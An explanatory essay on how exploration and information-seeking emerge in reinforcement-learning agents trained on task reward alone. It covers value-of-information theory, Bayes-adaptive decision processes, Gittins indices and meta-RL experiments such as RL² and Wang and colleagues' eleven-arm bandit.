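# Exploration and information gathering that emerge from task reward alone

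## What does it mean for exploration to emerge without a bonus?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving scores for the results. Exploration means trying things in order to find out about them. Designers have usually built it in, either by making some of the program's actions random or by giving the program a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. Some trained systems, however, search and test things even though they are scored only on the task. Researchers call this exploration emergent because nobody designed the score to reward it.

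### Agents, rewards and the choice to explore

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes something, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into the next action, or into a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical weights.

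Training aims to maximize the expected return, the sum of the rewards over an episode (one attempt at the task, from start to reset). Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting discourages exploration in particular, because information tends to lead to reward only later.

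*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) uses a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen as its running example. The pots are in closed cabinets and the spices are on high shelves. The chef's basic problem is partial observation, meaning that what it currently sees leaves out facts that affect what it should do. A good policy then needs memory, so that the chef can recall what was in a cabinet after closing it.

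Suppose one mediocre pan is in plain sight. The chef can start frying at once, which is exploitation, meaning that it takes the action that looks best given what it already knows. Or it can explore by opening cabinets first, which produces no food while it lasts. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the risk on each side. An agent that visits only a small part of its environment makes poor decisions because it knows too little, while an agent that keeps looking into unfamiliar parts misses reward it could have had. How much the chef should explore depends a good deal on how long it will stay. A thorough search is worth the time if the chef will be cooking dinner for a month, but the pan in sight is good enough for a single omelette.

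### What a bonus adds, and what is left without it

When a task gives reward only rarely, an agent may wander for a long time without any sign of what works. Designers often respond by adding a second source of reward. Amin and colleagues write the total as the task reward combined with a bonus term, and the simplest combination is a weighted sum:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The number β sets how much the bonus counts relative to the task reward. Some bonuses use visit counts. The program tracks the number of times N that it has taken a given action in a given situation, and the bonus shrinks as N grows, commonly as 1/√N. With β at 0.1, the first visit adds 0.1 to the reward and the hundredth adds 0.01. A chef rewarded this way earns points for opening a cabinet it has not opened before, even if the cabinet is empty.

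Another kind of bonus uses prediction error. The agent trains a separate model to predict what it will observe next, and the bonus is the size of the model's error, so surprising places earn a large bonus until the model has learned them. Some things, such as static on a television screen, never become predictable, and a naive version of this bonus would keep rewarding the agent for observing them. According to Amin and colleagues, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module of Pathak and colleagues (2017) addresses this by measuring the error only on features of the environment that the agent can affect or that affect the agent.

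Both bonuses reward gathering information whether or not it helps with the task. Beck and colleagues give the example of a chef, who could learn what decorations are on the kitchen wall but would never need to know. They also point out that an added reward changes which policy is optimal, which is why some designers gradually reduce the bonus to zero before training ends.

If β is zero from the start, opening a cabinet earns no immediate reward, or a slightly negative one if the task penalizes time. The reward can favour opening it only if that leads to a better meal later. Economists and decision theorists call this expected gain the value of information. A policy that is optimal for task reward alone therefore explores selectively. It ignores the wallpaper, and it stops opening cabinets when too little time remains to use what they hold. Removing the bonus removes the reward for novelty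 itself but keeps any task reward that comes from being well informed.

### Two loops of learning

An agent that trains on one fixed, fully visible task eventually has nothing left to find out. It may have explored during training, but the finished policy may not explore at all. For the finished policy to explore, the agent has to keep encountering tasks with something unknown in them.

Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, arranges this by training an agent across many related tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. An outer loop slowly changes the network's weights across the whole set of tasks. An inner loop adapts quickly to the current task, and in the agents that matter most here, this adaptation takes place in the network's memory. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the division with a racing game in which rain makes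 each track slippery to a different degree. The outer loop learns how to drive, which is common to all the tracks, and the inner loop finds out as quickly as possible how slippery the current track is.

The inner loop needs time on the same task. A task block is a series of episodes on one task during which the agent keeps its memory, so it can use what it learned early in the block later in that block. When the block ends, the memory resets and a new task begins.

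Two founding papers from 2016 use "trial" and "episode" in opposite senses. In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), a trial contains several episodes, whereas in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), an episode contains up to 150 trials. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) uses the less ambiguous term "task block".

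| Source | One attempt | Series on the same task, with memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | episode | trial |
| Wang and colleagues | trial | episode |
| Beck and colleagues | episode | trial, or lifetime |
| Rentschler and Roberts | episode | task block |

### Exploration by the agent and exploration by its training

The two loops help separate two kinds of exploration that are often conflated. Learned exploration is what the trained agent does as part of its policy, with its weights fixed. Training-time exploration is variation that the training procedure adds so that the learner can find useful behaviour by chance in the first place. Beck and colleagues make nearly the same distinction and call the outer-loop kind "meta-exploration". They add that the distinction can blur because both loops learn from the same data.

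The simplest form of training-time exploration is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best. Another form adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the training objective. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. For two actions, it is about 0.69 when each has a probability of one half and about 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%. The entropy term discourages the policy from concentrating on one action too early, but it rewards randomness whether or not the actions reveal anything.

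An agent trained with one of these aids can still explore afterwards for unrelated reasons. Wang and colleagues trained their agents with an entropy term, reducing its coefficient from 1.0 to 0 during training in four experiments and holding it at a small constant value in others. They then froze the network's weights and tested the agents on fresh tasks, so any exploration in those tests came from the policy and the contents of its memory. Rentschler and Roberts trained their network entirely on recorded data in which every action was random. The network learned to estimate how much reward each action would bring, and that estimate included no bonus for trying something new.

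"No bonus" can therefore mean two things. On the looser standard, the agent is rewarded only for the task. The stricter standard also rules out anything else in training that is designed to encourage exploration, including entropy terms and data from random actions. Wang and colleagues meet only the looser standard, as do Rentschler and Roberts. HyperX, a method described by Beck and colleagues, adds novelty bonuses that fade away during training. It fails even the looser standard for most of its training, although the final stretch relies on task reward.

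Few experiments meet the stricter standard. RL² seems to meet it, though narrowly. Its agent received only task reward, and the training settings that Duan and colleagues list include no entropy term. But the policy draws its actions from probabilities, so even an untrained agent varies its behavior without the designers having to add anything. Some variation is necessary, because a learner that always did the same thing would have nothing to compare. The training algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization, also limits how far each update can move the policy, and Amin and colleagues discuss it among the remedies for policies that lose their variety too soon. Duan and colleagues, however, say they chose it because it performs well and needs little tuning.

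An experiment that meets the looser standard can show that a trained agent explores even though its reward included no bonus for exploring. Only an experiment that meets the stricter standard can also show that task reward was enough for the agent to discover this behaviour.

### What would count as evidence

Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions with the aim of acquiring information about the environment. We can't directly observe an aim in a neural network's behaviour, so a usable criterion has to refer to what the agent does. The clearest evidence of exploration is that an agent gives up immediate reward to get information that it later uses.

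An agent that acts at random fails this test. It gives up plenty of reward and comes across plenty of information, but its later choices do not depend on that information. Experimenters can check for such dependence by withholding the information. Wang and colleagues did this with bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among several slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. When they removed the signal showing how much the agent's last choice had paid, its performance dropped to chance.

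A high score is not enough to show that an agent seeks information either. Duan and colleagues compared their trained agent with a greedy rule, which always pulls the arm with the best record so far. With five arms and ten pulls, random choice earned 5.0 on average, the greedy rule 6.6 and the trained agent 6.7. The greedy rule places no value on information, but it does well because it treats an untried arm as if it had already paid once and failed once, an estimate of one half. An arm that pays poorly soon drops below that estimate, and the rule switches to an untried one. The gap was wider when there were more arms to learn about and more pulls in which to use what was learned. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the greedy rule earned 402.8 and the trained agent 438.9. Even then the score is indirect evidence, because an agent can also earn more by drawing better conclusions from the same pulls.

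Wang and colleagues ran an experiment where that could happen. They linked two arms so that if one gave a reward with probability p, the other did so with probability 1 − p. Each pull therefore gave information about both arms. Their agent beat standard bandit algorithms on this task, but they note that it could have done so while always choosing the arm it estimated to be better.

So they built a task in which getting information meant giving up immediate reward. Each block of the task allowed five pulls among eleven arms. One arm, the target, gave a reward of 5, and nine others gave 1. The target's position changed from block to block. The eleventh arm never gave more than 1, but the exact amount indicated the target's position. A reward of 0.2, for example, meant that the second arm was the target. On the first pull, the eleventh arm gave 0.55 on average, while a blind guess among the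 other ten gave 1.4. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first, giving up 0.85 in expected reward on that pull, and then used its remaining four pulls on the target. Both halves of the criterion can therefore be observed in individual choices rather than inferred from a total.

Few experiments are as clean. Rentschler and Roberts state much the same criterion, that an agent should forgo immediate reward for information that helps in later episodes, but they measure it mainly by total reward, which does not rule out the other explanations. Some meta-RL set-ups leave the first few episodes of each block out of the objective, which Beck and colleagues call free exploration. The agent gives up no reward by exploring then, so only its later use of the information can count as evidence. The criterion also excludes exploration that sacrifices no reward, as when the action with the highest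 immediate reward is also the most informative.

Passing the test also doesn't show how general the behaviour is. In Wang and colleagues' task, the informative arm was always the eleventh. An agent could pass by learning to pull that arm first and interpret the result, without being able to recognise a source of information it had not met in training.

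## Why is information worth paying for when only reward counts?

Wang and colleagues' agent gave up 0.85 in expected reward on its first pull to find out where the target was. Whether that was a good trade depends on the value of the information, which decision theorists knew how to calculate long before anyone trained a neural network on bandit problems.

### The value of free information

The value of information is the difference between two expected payoffs, one from choosing after an observation and one from choosing without it. If a stands for an action, u(a) for its payoff and e for a possible result of the observation, then

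value of information = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[u(a) | e] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

In the first term, the agent sees the result and then picks the best action for it, while in the second it has to pick a single action for all possible results.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, use the example of a bet on a horse called Red Rum that wins or loses the bettor $1. Suppose she thinks the horse has a 40% chance of winning. The bet would lose her 20 cents on average, so she stays out. A tipster then offers her a forecast. He predicts a win half the time, and she thinks the horse has a 70% chance if he predicts a win and a 10% chance if he doesn't. She would bet after a favourable forecast, expecting to make 40 cents, and stay out after an unfavourable one. The forecast is therefore worth 20 cents to her, since it is favourable half the time, and she should buy it at any price below that. If the two chances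 were 45% and 35% instead, the forecast would still change her beliefs, but it would be worth nothing because she would stay out either way.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that the expected value of information is never negative when the observation is free. For each possible result, the informed agent takes the best action given that result. It could still take the action it would have chosen in ignorance, so it can't expect to do worse than before. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and shows that the informed agent expects to do strictly better unless the observation makes no difference to its choice. The paper also traces the idea back before Good, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

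The guarantee concerns expectations only. A tip can mislead, and on a particular day the bettor may wish she hadn't listened.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Ahmed and Salow explain that information is "free" only if getting it requires giving up no money, time or other opportunity. An agent in an environment almost never gets free information, since even opening a cabinet uses up a step. Good's theorem establishes that the information itself has no negative value, but the agent still has to compare that value with what it gives up to get the information.

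The theorem also assumes that gathering information does not change whatever the agent's payoff depends on. Other people can easily break this assumption. An insurer might offer a customer cover at a standard price but refuse it on learning that she has taken a genetic test. Even if the test result is useful to her, she could be worse off for having taken the test. The theorem is safest to apply to a lone decision-maker whose surroundings do not react to what it knows.

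Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. A person glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of sixty positions, and she can only narrow it down to three neighbouring ones. For 60 cents each, she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd or one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, she gives each a 50% chance of winning and buys neither. If the hand is at 53, her glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. If the hand is at an even position, she buys the bet on odd and loses. She can therefore work out in advance that looking will cost her 60 cents. Good's proof assumes that the possible results of an observation do not overlap, and here they do. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether this is the right account of what she learns from the glance.

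Their other counterexample involves people who care about the spread of their payoffs as well as the average, and who may therefore reasonably turn down free information. It does not apply to a standard reinforcement-learning agent, whose training objective is an average. Faulty processing is more of a worry. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work showing that forgetting, or taking a signal at face value, can also make information harmful. A trained network with an unreliable memory therefore has no guarantee that gathering information will help it.

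### Making beliefs part of the state

Good's decision-maker looks once and then acts once. A reinforcement-learning agent acts many times, and a single action can bring both reward and information. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied this problem, which he called dual control, from 1960. A controller that does not know exactly how a machine responds has to use the same signals to steer it and to find out how it responds.

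The modern version is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Amin and colleagues credit Michael Duff's work of 2002 with the Bayes-adaptive formulation, which covers the case where the agent does not know those rewards and probabilities. It adds the agent's beliefs about them to the state. If s is the agent's situation and b its belief, the best expected return from that point is

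V(s, b) = maxₐ { E[r | s, b, a] + γ × E[V(s′, b′) | s, b, a] }

Here r is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next situation and b′ the agent's belief after using Bayes' rule to account for what it just saw. The equation has no term for information. An action that gives the agent useful information scores well because it leads to a belief from which the agent can get more reward, just as walking towards food scores well because it leads to a place where the agent can eat.

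Exploration no longer needs separate treatment in this enlarged problem. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) points out that an agent can act greedily, always taking the action with the highest value, and still behave Bayes-optimally if those values account for future changes in its beliefs. The greedy bandit rule differs only in that its values count just the next payoff.

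How the agent should act now also depends on its history, so two agents in the same kitchen should act differently if one has already looked in the cabinets. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) describes the typical result as a rough split between exploring early and collecting reward later. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a simple example in which an agent must reach a goal somewhere on the edge of a circle. The agent spends most of its effort searching around the edge unless it already knows the location, in which case it never needs to explore.

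V is hard to compute. There are usually too many possible beliefs to list, often infinitely many, and because the agent keeps learning, it may never return to an earlier belief. Most practical methods therefore approximate it.

John Gittins found an exception in 1979. His result applies to bandits with independent arms, where pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others, and to an agent that discounts future reward and never has to stop. As Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) explain in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the agent does best by computing a number for each arm separately, called the Gittins index, and always pulling the arm with the highest index. An arm's index is the best average reward per pull that the agent could get from it if free to give up on it at any time, with later pulls weighted less according to the discount factor.

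For example, suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives 1 or 0, and is equally likely to be a good arm that gives 1 on 80% of pulls or a bad one that gives 1 on 20%. Both arms have an expected reward of 0.5 per pull. With a discount factor of 0.7, A's index is 0.5. For B, consider the plan of pulling once, then stopping after a failure or continuing forever after a success. A success raises the expected reward of each later pull to 0.68. With later pulls discounted, the plan has an expected reward of 1.293 over 2.167 pulls, or about 0.60 per pull, so B's index is at least that. The extra 0.1 comes entirely from the agent's freedom to act on what it learns.

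### Five pulls among eleven arms

Gittins's theorem does not cover Wang and colleagues' task, because one arm gives information about the others. But the task is small enough to work out by hand from the payoffs given earlier: 5 for the target, 1 for each of the other nine candidates, and an average of 0.55 for the eleventh arm, which reveals the target. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out discounting at first.

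An agent that pulls the eleventh arm first earns 0.55 on average and learns where the target is. Each of its four remaining pulls earns 5, so its expected total is 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55.

The agent can instead search, trying the candidates one at a time and staying with the target once it finds it. The chance of having found it by the first pull is 1/10, by the second 2/10, and so on. Each pull earns 1, plus another 4 if the agent has found the target, so the expected reward on pull number k is 1 + 4 × k/10. Over five pulls, the expected total is 1.4 + 1.8 + 2.2 + 2.6 + 3.0 = 11.0.

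With two pulls, asking earns 0.55 + 5 = 5.55 and searching earns 1.4 + 1.8 = 3.2. With only one pull, searching earns more because the agent has no chance to use the answer.

| Pulls available | Ask first | Search the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 20.55 | 11.0 |

Asking at once is also better than asking later. An agent that tries one candidate first, and asks only if that fails, earns about 17.4 on average over five pulls. Asking first would still beat searching if the informative arm gave a reward of −8 instead of 0.55. It would earn 12 in total, compared with 11 for searching.

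Wang and colleagues trained their agent on this task with a discount factor of 0.8 for future rewards. Discounting lowers the totals to 12.36 for asking and 6.81 for searching, but asking still earns more. Searching would become the better choice only if the discount factor fell below about 0.22.

The trained agent's strategy of asking once and then staying with the target was therefore the best available. A second question would have reduced its reward by 4.45 and given it no new information.

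Wang and colleagues compared the agent with two standard bandit algorithms. Thompson sampling randomly draws a guess about the arms' payoffs from the possibilities, according to their probability given the evidence so far, and pulls the arm that would be best if the guess were right. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds an allowance for uncertainty to each arm's average payoff, with a larger allowance for arms it has tried less often, and pulls the arm with the highest sum.

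Thompson sampling never pulled the informative arm, even though the experimenters gave it the true probabilities. It searched the candidates and stayed with the target if it found it. The informative arm never yields more than 1 and some candidate always yields 5, so the informative arm is not the best one to pull under any guess about the arms. UCB did even worse because it starts by trying every arm once and continues even after finding the target. With eleven arms and five pulls, it never finishes that first round, and its expected total reward is at most 7.

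This comparison is somewhat unfair to the two algorithms because, according to Wang and colleagues, they cannot use dependencies between arms. But it shows that a method can explore a great deal and still miss the one action that is useful only for the information it provides.

### When it pays to stop looking

In the one-pull version of the task, an agent that maximizes task reward should not ask. If it asked anyway, it would be acting out of habit or some motive other than reward.

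An intrinsic bonus can change this. Suppose the agent receives an extra reward of β for each bit of information it gains about the target's position. The informative arm always provides 3.32 bits, enough to identify one of ten possibilities. A candidate arm provides 0.47 bits on average, because pulling it usually rules out only that arm. If β is above about 0.30, the agent gets more reward from the informative arm even on its last pull, when it can no longer use the information.

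When only reward counts, it can be sensible to stop exploring while much is still unknown. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) describes a method that estimates what an exploratory action could be worth and takes this into account when choosing actions. An agent using this method starts exploiting before it is very confident about every part of its environment. Duan and colleagues suggest that their trained agent did something similar on randomly generated tasks with 140 unknown quantities. Ten episodes were too few to estimate them all, and the agent outscored the standard methods, perhaps because it started exploiting sooner.

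The economist Michael Rothschild showed in "A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing" (1974) that a shop following the best possible policy may settle permanently on the worse of two prices. The shop doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each price, and each sale or refusal gives it information only about the price it charged. After a run of bad luck with the better price, the shop no longer expects further tests to repay their cost, so it stops testing and never finds out that it was wrong.

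Arms A and B from the Gittins example can show how this happens in a simpler case, where only one arm is uncertain. The agent should try B first, since B has the same expected reward as A and may turn out to be better. If B fails, the chance that it is the good arm drops from 1/2 to 1/5, and its expected reward drops to 0.32, which is 0.18 less than A's. Even if a second try revealed for certain whether B is good, the agent would have only a 1/5 chance of gaining 0.3 on each later pull. With a discount factor of 0.7, all the later pulls together count for 2.33 immediate ones, so the expected gain is at most 0.2 × 0.3 × 2.33 = 0.14. This is less than the 0.18 the agent would expect to lose by trying B again, so it should give up on B after one failure and never return to it.

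A good B fails on its first pull 20% of the time, and the agent then abandons it. The agent can also abandon it later, if failures come to outnumber successes, which brings the total risk to 25%. In those cases the agent earns 0.5 per pull forever when it could have averaged 0.8, even though it chose correctly given what it knew. A more patient agent runs a smaller risk. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should give up only when failures outnumber successes by two, which happens with a good B one time in sixteen. Some risk remains as long as the agent discounts the future at all.

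UCB behaves differently on the same two arms. In the version that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give, the allowance for an arm is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of the current pull and n is the number of times the algorithm has pulled that arm. Because t keeps rising, the allowance for a neglected arm grows until the algorithm tries it again. If B fails on its first pull, UCB returns to it on the fifth pull overall. It then keeps returning to whichever arm looks worse, at longer and longer intervals.

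Not every bonus has this effect. A count-based bonus of β/√N stays the same while the agent leaves an arm alone, so a small one may never bring the agent back to B. UCB's bonus grows during that time, so the algorithm never abandons the better arm for good, but it also never stops returning to the worse one. Those extra pulls are worthwhile over an unlimited future without discounting. But for an agent with a discount factor of 0.7, a discovery made twenty pulls from now counts for less than a thousandth of one made now.

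## How does training on task reward produce an agent that explores?

The optimal policies calculated so far depend on knowing the exact probabilities behind each task. In 2016, Duan et al. and Wang et al. trained agents that instead learned how much to explore from the rewards they received. The two groups used nearly the same training method.

### One task block, step by step

Both procedures repeat these steps many thousands of times:

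1. The training program draws a task at random from the task distribution, such as a bandit with new payout probabilities or a maze with a new layout. It does not tell the agent which task it has drawn.
2. The program resets the agent's memory to a fixed starting state.
3. The agent acts. At each step its network receives the current observation, its own previous action and the reward that followed.
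4. When an episode ends, the environment restarts, but the task stays the same and the agent keeps its memory.
5. When the task block ends, the program returns to the first step and draws a new task.

As experience accumulates, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely.

The memory is the hidden state of a recurrent neural network, a list of numbers that the network updates at each step and passes on to the next. Duan and colleagues used 256 memory units, and Wang and colleagues used 48 for their bandit tasks. The training algorithm uses reward to change the weights, and the network also receives reward as an input, which it can use to infer what kind of task it is in.

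If w stands for the weights and p for the task distribution, training maximizes

J(w) = E over tasks M drawn from p [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where t counts every step in the task block, across all its episodes.

### Where the pressure to explore comes from

The agent learns to explore because the objective adds up reward over the whole block, so an early action can earn credit for the later reward it makes possible. The objective has no separate term for exploration.

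Suppose a block consists of two pulls on a bandit with two arms. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 in every task. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in half of the tasks and 0.2 in the other half. A is better for a single pull, because its expected reward is 0.55 and B's is 0.5. Over two pulls, an agent that always chooses A averages 1.10. An agent that starts with B can stay with B after a success, which raises B's expected reward to 0.68, and switch to A after a failure. This agent averages 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 1.115. Compared with always choosing A, it loses 0.05 on the first pull and gains 0.065 on the second.

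Starting with B is only worthwhile if the agent uses the result. If it switches to A regardless of the result, its expected reward is only 1.05. Starting with B therefore raises the expected reward only after the network has learned to use the result.

Training on task reward can produce exploration because an untrained policy is close to random and starts with B in about half of the blocks. In those blocks, pulling B again earns more than A after a success and less than A after a failure, so the network learns to respond to the result. Starting with B then begins to earn more than starting with A, and training makes it more likely. Before that, though, training pushes the first pull towards A, and if the policy stops trying B too early, it may never learn the better strategy.

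### What the 2016 agents achieved

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandits in which each arm gave a reward of 1 or 0, with the probability of a 1 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They averaged the total reward over 1,000 bandits for each combination of number of arms and number of pulls. They gave the Gittins index and Thompson sampling the true distribution of these probabilities, and tuned the settings of the other methods separately for each combination.

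| Pulls | Arms | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins approximation | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
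| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² scored slightly higher than the Gittins approximation, 83.5 to 82.8. This does not contradict Gittins's theorem, because the number of pulls was fixed and the researchers had to approximate the indices.

The agent did worst relative to the Gittins approximation with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where it scored 438.9 and the approximation scored 463.7. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the approximation scores 1, the agent scored 0.88.

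Duan and colleagues tested whether the shortfall arose because the network could not represent a good enough strategy. They trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins method, and it matched that method's performance on new bandits. Since the network could carry out the strategy, they concluded that the reinforcement-learning algorithm in the outer loop caused the shortfall.

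Imitation is easier because the network is given the right action at every step, including the exploratory ones. An agent learning from reward has to find those actions by chance and then connect them with payoffs that may come hundreds of pulls later. The discount factor may also have contributed to the gap. Duan and colleagues trained with γ at 0.99, so a reward 100 pulls away counted for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 499 pulls away for less than 1%, while the final score counted all rewards equally. The imitation test rules out the network as the cause, but it does not distinguish between a weak training algorithm and an objective that gave too little weight to distant reward.

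Results on randomly generated tasks with ten states and five actions followed a similar pattern. Over ten episodes of ten steps each, RL² earned 156.2. The best standard method, which adds an explicit bonus for rarely visited states and actions, earned 150.2. Over 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7, less than the 1,973.9 earned by an optimistic extension of Thompson sampling but well above the greedy method's 1,578.5. Duan and colleagues suggest that longer task blocks make the outer-loop problem harder to solve.

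They also tested the method in three-dimensional mazes, where the agent saw only images from its own viewpoint. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching a target, lost 0.04 for every step, and received a small penalty for hitting a wall. Each task block had two episodes in the same maze, with the target in the same place. In successful attempts in small mazes it had not seen in training, the agent took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. At 0.04 a step, the shorter route increased its reward by about 0.53. In larger mazes than any it had trained on, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8.

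The second trip was shorter because the agent remembered something from the first. But the maze results are weaker evidence of exploration than the eleven-arm bandit, because the agent had to search for the target to earn any reward in the first episode, so it didn't have to give up reward for information. It also sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. When Duan and colleagues let it continue for more episodes than it had trained on, its average in the small mazes rose again to between 42.6 and 43.9 steps.

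The maze figures come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly with the random starting weights. Wang and colleagues also averaged their bandit results over the best five of 100 combinations of training settings, although they chose those five using different test tasks from the ones they reported. On a harder visual task, where the agent had to learn which of two unfamiliar images brought a reward, their better network reached top performance in 43% of runs with the best settings. These experiments show that the procedure can produce agents that seek and use information, but it did not do so reliably.

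### The strategy depends on the training tasks

Wang and colleagues also examined how well a learned strategy carries over to different tasks. They trained agents on five versions of a two-armed bandit, with 100 pulls per block. In one version the arms were independent. In the other four the payout probabilities added up to 1, and the experimenters varied the gap between them.

The agent trained on independent arms did better on them than Thompson sampling and UCB but worse than Gittins. It did worse on linked arms than the agents trained with linked arms, because it had never learned to use the link. Those agents did worse than it did on independent arms.

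Wang and colleagues suggest that these agents relied on a link between the arms that no longer existed. Suppose one arm gives a reward 60% of the time and the other 90%. An agent that assumes the probabilities add up to 1 will try the first arm, estimate that the second gives a reward only 40% of the time, and see no reason to test it. This is sensible when the arms are linked, because every pull is equally informative about both, but when they are independent, the assumption prevents the exploration the agent needs.

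The strategies carried over to some tasks outside their training distribution. Agents trained on linked arms with payout probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 also did well when the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6, which makes the better arm harder to identify. They did about as well as agents trained on that harder version, or slightly better. But the agents trained on the harder version did relatively poorly on the other linked versions. How well the strategies carry over depends on both the assumptions the training tasks share and whether those tasks are easy enough to learn from.

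A varied task distribution can also teach the agent to adjust how it learns. In another experiment, the payout probabilities changed quickly in some blocks and slowly in others, and the agent had to infer which kind of block it was in. Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning rule to the agent's choices. The fitted learning rate, which measures how strongly recent results affect the next choice, was higher in the fast-changing blocks. The agent's weights were already frozen, so this adjustment took place in its memory.

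### Why training approximates Bayes-optimal behaviour

Three years later, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explained why this kind of training should lead towards Bayes-optimal behaviour. Its argument starts with prediction, where the agent takes no actions.

Suppose each training block uses a coin with a different bias, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and a network has to predict each flip. Out of 12,000 blocks, about 4,000 will begin with two heads. About 3,000 of those will continue with a third, because coins that favour heads are more common among blocks that begin this way. A network that minimizes its prediction error will therefore learn to give heads a probability of 3/4 after two heads. Bayes' rule gives exactly the same answer:

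P(next | history) = Σ_θ P(θ | history) × P(next | θ, history)

Here θ is the hidden task, in this case the coin's bias. The network only has to learn the average of what follows each history. It doesn't have to compute this sum, because the tasks that produce a given history already occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. This works only if the network never sees θ and its memory starts each block in the same state.

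The same reasoning applies to rewards. For any history and action, the average future reward across training blocks is the expected reward given everything the agent could know at that point. If the agent chooses the action with the highest average at this step and every later one, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy. Its history replaces the belief b in the Bayes-adaptive equation.

A network's predictions don't affect how the coin lands, but an agent's actions determine which histories it encounters, and the rewards that follow an early action depend on how well the agent acts later. Ortega and colleagues therefore combine estimation with gradual improvement of the policy. In their example algorithm, the network estimates the future reward of each action and corrects the estimate using the reward it receives plus its estimate for the next step. The agent acts at random at first, then increasingly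 favours the actions with higher estimates. That early randomness is training-time exploration, so even this theoretical procedure meets only the looser of the two standards for doing without a bonus.

The theory describes the best policy that training could find, but does not guarantee that training will find it. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training will succeed. The network needs enough memory to track whatever matters in the history, and the training algorithm has to reach the optimum. The theory also does not predict how the agent will respond to histories that never occurred in training, such as ones longer than the training blocks.

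Ortega and colleagues also argue that the same kind of learning can occur when nobody has divided training into tasks. An agent with limited memory that processes an endless stream of data must eventually keep returning to some memory state. Each stretch between two returns works like a task block, since the agent starts in the same state while the hidden circumstances differ. They call this spontaneous meta-learning and describe it as an open problem for AI safety, because designers cannot easily control what the agent learns to do. They support the argument with a mathematical sketch about prediction but no experiment.

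### Comparing trained agents with optimal ones

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using tasks simple enough to calculate the optimal behaviour. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with blocks of 20 steps, and trained ten networks on each. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes the study as the first targeted comparison of its kind.

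The trained networks made predictions almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones, and on the bandit tasks they earned almost the same reward as an agent using Gittins indices. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but ended up behaving alike.

For the bandits, Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards because several different policies can be optimal. This comparison cannot detect departures from the optimal policy that do not lower reward. Exploration also makes little difference in short bandits. In Duan and colleagues' tests with ten pulls, the greedy rule came within 0.3 of RL² in every case. The match in reward is therefore stronger evidence that the agents performed well than that they explored optimally.

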